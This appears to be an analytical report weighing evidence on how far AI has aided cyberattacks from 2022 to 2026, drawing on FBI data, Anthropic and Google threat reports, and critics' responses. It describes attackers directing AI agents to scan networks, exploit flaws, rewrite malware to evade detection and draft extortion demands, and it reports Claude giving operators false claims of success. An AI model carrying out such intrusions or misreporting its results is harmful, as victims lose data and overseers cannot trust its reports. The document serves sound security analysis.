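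The FBI's "AI Related" label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so it can include crimes committed without AI and miss crimes that used it. Someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading might mention AI even if the scammers wrote every message by hand. Missed cases are probably more common. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different-looking conversations, but each victim sees only one. A victim also can't know who or what wrote the code behind a fake website.

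The FBI cites the gap between investment losses linked to AI ($632 million) and all investment losses (more than $8 billion) as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most scammers hadn't used AI. If one in five victims of scams that used AI noticed it, the true share of losses involving AI would be about 21 per cent, rather than the reported 4.3. If one in twenty noticed, it would be about 86 per cent. The reported share therefore puts no useful upper limit on how much fraud involves AI.

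Even the true share would not measure uplift, because some of these scammers would have stolen the same money without AI.

### Did losses grow faster after ChatGPT?

Total losses avoid part of this problem, because victims report missing money whether or not they noticed that AI was used. According to the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report*, annual losses rose from $2.7 billion in 2018 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 40 per cent a year. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022, so it can explain almost none of that growth. From 2022 to 2025 losses grew by about 27 per cent a year, but the average annual increase in dollars rose from $1.9 billion to $3.5 billion.

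The slower percentage growth is evidence against a sudden AI-driven boom in fraud, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect, because nobody knows how losses would have changed without it. Cryptocurrency strongly affected losses in both periods. Investment scams involving cryptocurrency cost victims $907 million in 2021, $2.57 billion a year later and $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to work on them. These groups already had very cheap labour to write messages, which limits how much a chatbot could save them.

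Business email compromise is a better test of how much AI's writing helps criminals. The criminal poses as someone such as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment, so fluent, well-researched emails should help. Losses from this crime rose from just over $2.7 billion in 2022 to only just over $3.0 billion in 2025, while total losses doubled. Better defences may have hidden some of AI's effect, but AI-written emails clearly did not cause a surge in this crime.

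The phishing figures are more worrying. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to about $1,130. We would expect fewer but costlier attacks if criminals were using AI to choose and persuade their targets more carefully. But the change could also come from how people report phishing or how the FBI sorts complaints, since it gives each complaint only one crime type. The phishing losses are also small compared with the $3 billion lost to business email compromise, which often begins with phishing.

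### Testing AI-written phishing

An experiment could in principle separate AI's effect from everything else that changed after 2022, but sending people personalised attacks to see who falls for them raises serious ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of AI-written emails that draw on people's public social media posts, instead measured how suspicious participants rated emails. One group rated three AI-written phishing emails and two harmless ones. The other rated three real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's eCrime Exchange database and two harmless ones.

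This design can show whether AI-written phishing looks convincing, which was the researchers' aim, but it is less suited to measuring how much AI helps attackers. Emails usually enter such a database because somebody recognised them as phishing, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones that succeed. A fairer comparison would give a human writer and an AI system the same facts about each target. Participants rating emails for a study may also behave differently from employees clearing their inboxes.

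Even if AI reliably got more people to click on phishing links, that would not lead directly to losses, because the criminal would still have to turn each captured account into money.

### The claim that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks

The FBI's figures are least informative about ransomware. Only 16 ransomware complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and none of those reported a loss. The $32 million total for all ransomware losses excludes lost business, and some victims gave no amount.

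In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security. They collected data on 2,811 attacks, labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled", and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. That came to 2,272 attacks, or 80.83 per cent, including 815 by LockBit.

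The method assumes that a group which uses AI at all uses it in every attack. The evidence for the labels was also poor. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page with a title describing the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the study period. The paper also listed WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

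The evidence of AI use was stronger for FunkSec, one of the eight groups. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, wrote in Tech Monitor that FunkSec had probably used generative AI to help develop its software, though he called such cases exceptions. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks. If only its attacks had been counted as involving AI, the headline figure would have been 2.6 per cent, and that would still be too high unless AI mattered in every one of them.

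The claim became stronger as it spread. In its statistics, the paper attributed the attacks to groups that used AI. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a security news site, said that AI had powered the attacks themselves and that criminals were deploying AI agents to run whole campaigns. The percentage had two decimal places and came from a famous university, which may be why people repeated it before anyone examined how the authors had reached it.

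Security researchers eventually criticized MIT's paper on AI-driven ransomware. Kevin Beaumont dismissed its findings as almost complete nonsense and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT then took the paper down and said a revised version was on the way, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Beaumont, who responds to cyberattacks for a living, also said that serious incident-response companies all report attackers getting in by the same familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and targeting devices that nobody has updated (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). This is a good reason to doubt that AI had transformed how ransomware gangs break in. AI could still have helped at other stages, such as writing malware or sorting through stolen files, where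 its use might leave no trace on the victim's network. AI companies can sometimes see that help directly because they have records of what attackers asked their models to do.

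## What did AI contribute to the attacks reported in 2024 and 2025?

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* described what each of five state-linked hacking groups had asked OpenAI's models to do. Microsoft already knew some of the computers and accounts these groups relied on and passed the details to OpenAI, which closed the groups' OpenAI accounts.

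Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine, and sought help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and experts who study the country, and drafted text probably meant for phishing emails to them. It also asked about vulnerabilities that were already public. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built, and asked how to avoid detection on a compromised machine. The Chinese group Charcoal Typhoon debugged scripts, translated messages and researched companies. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, mostly used the model as a search engine, looking up intelligence agencies and public figures. The model refused its request for code that looked malicious.

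Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool". It had seen no significant attack that used the models it monitored, and no particularly novel technique. OpenAI found that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could do with public tools that used no AI.

The two companies could see only part of the activity. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups but published a sample of five, all of which it already knew. It could report only on their use of OpenAI's service. Both companies also sold these models and had a reason to sound reassuring. But other evidence from the period is consistent with their accounts, and much state-linked use still looked similar in late 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), for instance, describes a China-linked attacker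 that used Google's Gemini model for help with cloud systems it did not know well. Google classed this as a productivity gain rather than a novel capability.

Relying on a model also exposed attackers. An Iranian group that had depended on public tools began developing its own malware with Gemini's help. The group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the group's campaign.

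### One extortionist and 17 organisations

By the summer of 2025, some attackers were using AI agents to carry out parts of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

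Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and identified vulnerable ones. During the break-ins, it helped collect passwords, find important servers and disguise malware as Microsoft software. It then sorted the stolen records, used victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

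The use of AI after the break-in may be the most important part of this case. Hughes and colleagues argued that cybercrime grows when criminals automate its tedious administrative work, and found almost no sign that they were using AI to do so. GTG-2002 used a model for some of this work, having it read the stolen files, set the ransom and draft the demands. Anthropic did not report how much the victims paid, or any use of AI to launder money.

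Anthropic has been inconsistent about how much the operator did. In August it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote of the same case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". By then it was comparing the extortion with a more automated attack.

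The operator was probably not a beginner, because they had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods for each stage of an intrusion. Klein claimed that one sophisticated person could now do what had required a team of such people. This fits Lim's view that attackers with some skill gain the most. Without AI, such an attacker would realistically have worked in a small gang that bought access from a broker and shared the proceeds, so AI mainly reduced the need for partners.

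Another case in the August report is better evidence that AI can create new attackers. A seller based in Britain offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and, judging by the conversations with Claude, could not have written its encryption or fixed its faults alone. Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners like this on forums and found hardly any. However, Anthropic gave no figures for sales or victims, so the ransomware may have been another fragile tool like those Hughes and colleagues describe.

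Anthropic also found that a skilled Chinese attacker had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam, and had apparently broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The attacker used Claude for advice and programming in 12 of the 14 categories of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This wide use shows the attacker found Claude helpful, but an attacker this skilled might have broken into the same networks without it.

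### LAMEHUG, malware that queried a language model

The group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard overlaps with one that other security companies call APT28. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) linked APT28, with moderate confidence, to a new malicious program called LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers posed as a ministry official and sent the program to government bodies from a hijacked email account. On an infected computer, it gathered details of the machine, copied documents from the usual folders and sent it all to the attackers.

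Spies have long used programs that do what LAMEHUG does. Programmers normally write the commands into the malware, but LAMEHUG got them from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model on the website Hugging Face. It sent a request in plain English and ran the commands the model returned without checking them. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

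MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) also describes the malware as the first known of its type, but most of the techniques in the entry are familiar, such as email attachments, Windows commands and copying files. According to CSIS, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication. This is unsurprising because the requests were fixed in advance and a competent programmer could have written the resulting commands in minutes.

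The attackers may have hoped that antivirus software would miss commands that were not in the file. But this made the malware dependent on its connection to the model, without which it could not collect anything. Google did not confirm whether the AI function was reliable in practice, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

Google listed four other malicious programs with AI features that it detected in 2025. Two were still experimental and two were in use. One of those in use, QUIETVAULT, stole programmers' login credentials and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

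### GTG-1002 and the division of work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it believes was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. It published its findings on 13 November and named the attackers GTG-1002. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

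Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

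The attackers had written a program that ran several Claude Code agents at once, connected them to hacking tools and kept track of their results. Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages:

| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose each organisation and started the system |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed possible weak points, for several targets at once | Gave the initial direction and reviewed the findings |
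| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Found flaws, then wrote, tested and used exploits | Approved the move from testing to breaking in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, created a hidden account and sorted data by its value to spies | Approved what to take |
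| Keeping records | Documented the systems, passwords and stolen data | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In one example from Anthropic, agents took one to four hours to find a vulnerability, build an exploit and explore the system behind it, and a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work. In another, agents took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. If the agents' shortest time in each example is matched with the person's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the person accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time.

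### What the 80 to 90 per cent measures

The most quoted finding is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic's report applies this figure to "tactical" work and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, defined the figure more clearly in sworn testimony to Congress on 17 December 2025. He said that Claude automated about 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In the remaining tasks, people reviewed its output and directed it.

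AI's share of the tasks in an attack depends on how someone counts them. Testing 100 passwords could count as one task or 100, while a two-minute decision to break into a government agency counts as one task, however serious its consequences. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and did not publish a list of tasks that would let others repeat the count.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the system before the agents started. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part.

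Anthropic also says, in a shorter article with the same title as its full report, that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The agents could work for hours between these decisions, but they did not choose the victims or decide on their own to break in.

### Few successes and some false ones

Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successes, or 10 to 17 per cent of attempts if that means three to five. But the organisations breached included major technology companies and government agencies.

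Some press coverage made the campaign sound more successful than it was. The CyberScoop article, though sceptical overall, begins by saying Anthropic claimed that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number the group targeted. Anthropic also misstated the speed of the attack. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* still gives a rate of thousands of actions per second.

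Claude also produced false reports of success. It listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to spend some of the time they had saved checking its results. Anthropic calls such false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An unreliable agent can still be useful if its mistakes are quick to find. Testing a password takes moments, but a spy may have to read a stolen document to know whether it is valuable. Anthropic did not say how often Claude was wrong or how long the checking took, so we can't tell how much these errors reduced the time it saved.

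### The case against Anthropic's account

Many security researchers distrusted the report, mainly because they couldn't check it. Companies that describe an attack usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as server addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can search their networks for the same intruders. Anthropic published none, and did not name the victims or the hacking tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with the previous month's report by the security company Volexity, which did publish indicators. Volexity concluded that another group with suspected links to China was using language models, but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

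Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. Graham told Congress the same under oath, which is some reason to believe the campaign happened. But none of the recipients' findings appear in the public accounts. The descriptions of what the attackers did in MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* rest on Anthropic's own report, so they don't independently confirm it.

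Critics also objected that the methods were ordinary. Kevin Beaumont, who had criticised the MIT ransomware paper, said that security teams could already detect all of the techniques. Tech Monitor quotes another security researcher, Michał Woźniak, calling the campaign "fancy automation". Anthropic largely agrees about the methods, reporting that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which security professionals use to test their own defences. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally novel techniques.

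Beaumont went further and wrote that the operational impact "should likely be zero" because existing detection would work, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). That doesn't follow, because if Anthropic's account is accurate, existing detection did not prevent several break-ins at organisations that should have had good security. Daniel Card, another critic, complained that most organisations can't enforce decent passwords or update the servers they know about. If so, attackers with enough labour can do a lot of damage by applying ordinary techniques widely.

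David Sancho of Trend Micro argued in Tech Monitor that such a campaign collapses once the AI company notices it and withdraws access to its model. This does limit attackers, and Anthropic closed the accounts, but it detected the campaign up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack. The intruders also seem to have given other teams their access to the victims' systems, and those teams would not have needed Claude to keep using it.

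Anthropic also stood to gain from the story. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The report recommends AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. Graham used the same testimony to ask for limits on China's access to advanced chips.

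However, Anthropic also admitted that its product had helped spies break into companies and governments, and it volunteered the failures and false results that its critics later cited. LeCun's employer had released open models and had a stake in how governments regulated them. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, especially for a figure as loosely defined as the 80 to 90 per cent, but they don't show that the campaign was invented.

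Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked in CyberScoop why a Chinese state group that could have used a private model chose an American service that was likely to catch it. Saade suggested that the group wanted attention, but it may have wanted the best model available. Either way, AI companies mostly learn about attackers who use their services, so a more cautious group with its own model might never appear in their reports.

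### Was the saving in labour new?

The best reply to the critics is that the campaign needed very few people, even though its techniques were ordinary. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten, and said that the operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". He also said that in March 2025 attackers were copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware or phishing messages, and that by September one group had agents running most of an intrusion.

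Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, identified the main gap in this argument, which is that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Ordinary scanners already check thousands of machines without supervision, so AI's contribution to reconnaissance should be compared with automated scanning rather than manual work. Agents probably add more to tasks that would otherwise need a person to read and judge, such as working out what a stolen password opens or which records a spy would want.

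Building the system also took labour, which offsets some or all of what the agents saved. The campaign lasted about three and a half weeks, counting from the first confirmed attack to the end of Anthropic's ten-day response. If the agents did the work of ten people throughout, they saved about 35 weeks of one person's labour. Five developers working for seven weeks to build the system would have cancelled out that saving. Anthropic has not said how long the work took, but a system like this saves labour mainly when its owners can reuse it.

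The low success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have done. It might have broken into more of the 30 organisations, or had time to try only five. An attacker can tolerate many failures when each attempt takes little effort, although every failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

### How new was each case?

The table applies the four meanings of "new" to the main cases. It takes the companies' accounts as accurate.

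| Case | New technique? | New kind of attacker? | Much faster or cheaper? | Little human direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked accounts, 2024 | No | No | Slightly | No |
| GTG-2002 extortion | No | Partly: one person did a team's work | Yes | Partly: the operator still directed it |
| LAMEHUG | Only in how it obtained commands | No | No sign of it | Only in writing a few routine commands |
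| GTG-1002 espionage | No | No | Probably, if the attackers could reuse their system | Mostly, apart from key approvals |

The reported attacks used almost no new techniques, which supports the view that AI mainly makes attacks faster. GTG-1002 is the strongest case for the new-capability view, but only if needing very few people counts as a capability. A state that can already assemble ten skilled hackers could attack more targets, while a criminal who could never recruit ten would gain something closer to a new ability.

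Anthropic expects such gains to spread, and wrote that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. Its own evidence for this is thin, because GTG-1002 was well funded and had to build a complicated system first. But researchers at New York University built a similar system in 2025 that automated much of a ransomware attack, so a small team can do the engineering. Criminals have also long rented tools they could not have built themselves, and if someone packages and sells a system like GTG-1002's, the difficulty of building one will prevent far fewer attacks.

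## What have attackers done with AI agents in 2026?

The spies behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic called GTG-1002 had to build their own system for running AI agents. By autumn 2026, attackers could download similar systems for free, and several did. Between February and November, Google published four reports on attackers' use of AI, which show this change from one company's perspective.

### From productivity gains to working agents

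The February report, which covered the last months of 2025, described activity much like that of 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers save time on researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware, but no state-backed group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". One unidentified group used Google's Gemini model to search for email addresses and account credentials, then sent phishing emails to the same accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Attackers were showing interest in agents, but Google had not yet seen evidence of their use in real attacks. Anthropic had described GTG-1002 three months earlier, so even Google was seeing only part of the activity.

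By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described a suspected Chinese attacker who used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thought this work would be impractical to manage without AI. Malware had also become more flexible. The earlier LAMEHUG sent its model fixed requests, whereas PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, described the current screen to Gemini and carried out the taps and swipes Gemini returned.

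The September report added a case in which, according to CyberInsider, a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-stealing operation in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the operation took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. At that point, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

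### A zero-day that AI probably helped to find

In the most important case in the May report, several prominent criminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once. One of their exploits was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop.

The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, but only with a valid username and password. The programmer had written an exception into the code based on a mistaken assumption about what was safe to trust. Standard tools for finding flaws look for crashes or mishandled input, but this program ran as written. Finding the flaw requires working out what the programmer intended and seeing that the exception defeats it. Google thinks leading language models are increasingly good at this.

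Google's evidence that AI was involved comes from the style of the exploit. The script had long, tutorial-like explanations, detailed help menus and tidy, textbook-like formatting. It also included an invented severity score for the flaw, which nobody had yet scored. Google concluded with "high confidence" that a model had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit, but it did not think the model was Gemini.

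This evidence supports the claim that AI wrote the script much more strongly than the claim that AI found the flaw. A criminal who found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot for a script would have got the same explanations and invented score. The type of flaw makes it more plausible that AI found it, but human experts find mistakes in login logic too.

Google reported no victims. It told the software's maker about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The attack would also have required stolen passwords, which criminals can buy. The attackers were established criminals, so the case is poor evidence that AI gives beginners access to zero-days. But Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of anyone in the criminal underground using a model to discover a new vulnerability, in discussions up to December 2025, and that finding was probably out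 of date five months later.

### exploit_agent and the "era of autonomous attacks"

In November, Google described a system it named exploit_agent, which it had found on a server exposed to the internet. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. When the comparison pointed to a flaw, the system drafted an exploit and ran it against targets automatically. A person had to install the system and connect it to language models, but nobody had to approve an attack.

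Comments in the code were in Russian, including an instruction on where to enter the keys for the AI services. Google did not name a group or a state. Data on the server suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Some coverage went further than Google's findings. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. But it quotes Google as saying only that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Those steps take an attacker from a published update to a way into the victim's server, whereas an end-to-end attack would continue to the final objective, such as stealing data. The server did hold scripts for the later stages, including some that guessed passwords, some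 that installed webshells (small programs that let an attacker send commands to a captured web server), and one that deleted webshells left by rival attackers. Scripts like these existed long before language models, and a person may have run them.

Google also found victims' data on the server, so the operator had probably broken into at least one organisation. But Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some of the data could have been stolen using guessed passwords rather than AI-written exploits.

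Matthews quotes two statements from Google that seem to conflict. The company announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

Both claims can be true, because the company was talking about who carries out the steps of an attack and Hultquist was talking about which weaknesses attackers use. Both descriptions fit exploit_agent, which could go from an update to an attempted break-in without a person and used only flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to point models at N-days than at zero-days, since there is less code to search. Hultquist was also describing most attackers, while the announcement was based on the first few cases.

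exploit_agent does not clearly support either the acceleration view or the new-capability view. Its methods and targets were ordinary, but it removed the need for someone who can read a software update and write an exploit, which few ordinary criminals can do.

### How fast is fast?

Google's best example of speed involves PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. Attackers exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another campaign began that eventually hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, the company that tracked it, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one network, they gained control of the central administrator account within minutes. Information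 Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) adds that the models also tested known vulnerabilities and compiled lists of targets.

The PaperCut attackers took four days, whereas attackers without language models exploited Heartbleed and Log4Shell within hours. But the PaperCut attack was harder because it required combining two flaws. AI may matter most for flaws of this moderate difficulty, which used to take an attacker days of expert work to exploit.

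The number of exploits can also mislead. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and were probably written by AI. Google's count of zero-days exploited by attackers is more worrying. It reached 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. We would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers find flaws, but August is a single month, and the count does not show who or what found each flaw.

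### Attack tools anyone can download

CAIRN and PentAGI are open-source frameworks for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A user gives CAIRN a target and a goal in ordinary language, and it coordinates several AI agents to reach that goal. Google saw an attacker use CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Riley says these frameworks automate particular steps of an intrusion, a more modest role than exploit_agent's.

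Other companies found CAIRN in wider use. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three attackers had used it, some to steal money. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a campaign against organisations in those three sectors. The Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). GTG-1002 had succeeded in only a handful of roughly 30 attempts. The later attackers may have had better models or easier targets, so the two rates alone are weak evidence of progress.

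Amazon's case is the most detailed, because the operator left a CAIRN server open to the internet, exposing its prompts and results. Amazon's analysts found the server on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a list of East Asian universities' internet addresses and told them to gain a foothold on the machines. The agents then worked for about 48 hours without the operator choosing each step. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China, and high confidence that one of the flaws the agents found and exploited was a zero-day.

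AI agents found that flaw in 11 minutes, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). The flaw was in MONAI Label, open-source software for labelling medical images. Few expert hackers are likely to have spent time on such a program, so it is the kind of dull target that Ptacek expected agents to reach.

The same agents also spent hours on attacks that failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt that failed after 16 hours and 148 actions, even after the agents tried the five-year-old Log4Shell flaw. In another, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations. That is about 80 a minute, which an ordinary password-guessing program could easily match. A human expert would probably have given up on both much sooner, but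 the operator had little reason to care about the wasted time because the agents were doing the work.

### Three levels of automation in Japan

In October, Trend Micro's business security division, TrendAI, published an analysis of three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. AI did a different share of the work on each server. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes all three.

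The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing tool, which divided the work among 44 agents. The tool could automate every step from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing a report. Over a short period in October, it tested for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format.

A person led the second campaign, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and used a language model to plan and to write tools faster. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and stole land and commercial records, passwords and email data. In the third case, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October used AI only to write tools and scripts.

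The clearest theft described here came from the campaign that a person led, and it began with a default password, while the 44 agents kept the most orderly records. TrendAI argues that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". This agrees with Hultquist, though attackers who can try thousands of systems will find some that were safe only because nobody had tried them.

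### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the fullest evidence of what attackers stole. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable ones. In most of the hacking cases, agents did much of the work themselves, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

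In one case, GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic links to the known group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on making attackers replace their tools after each detection, but with this system replacement took little effort. The people involved mostly adjusted the automated workflows, although they also directed some of the intrusions. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

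Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters worked faster and less selectively. After breaking into a software provider, one affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens across more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Most of the group's intrusions began with stolen credentials, as they might have in 2020.

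Two other cases involved new flaws. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, ran agents around the clock to search security products and network equipment for vulnerabilities. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group's laboratory tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. Anthropic also saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations, but did not name any victim compromised through one of the new flaws.

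In the other case, in the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four websites. In the same operation, the activist's agents also took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, through a search page that a campaign-software company had left exposed. Anthropic does not make clear whether the activist or Claude first noticed the WordPress flaw. Still, this case is stronger evidence of harm than Google's May case, in which the criminals may never have used their exploit.

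Anthropic's cases show AI helping people who already had some technical skill do much more than they could have done alone. This is weaker than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The French activist had built a custom scanner.

Anthropic's September report also says that AI increases risk more by helping throughout an attack than by producing exploits in bulk. This sounds like the acceleration view, though Anthropic's own researchers, Carlini and colleagues, make the leading case for the new-capability view. Carlini's team tested Mythos Preview, whereas the report describes what attackers did with weaker models, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable.

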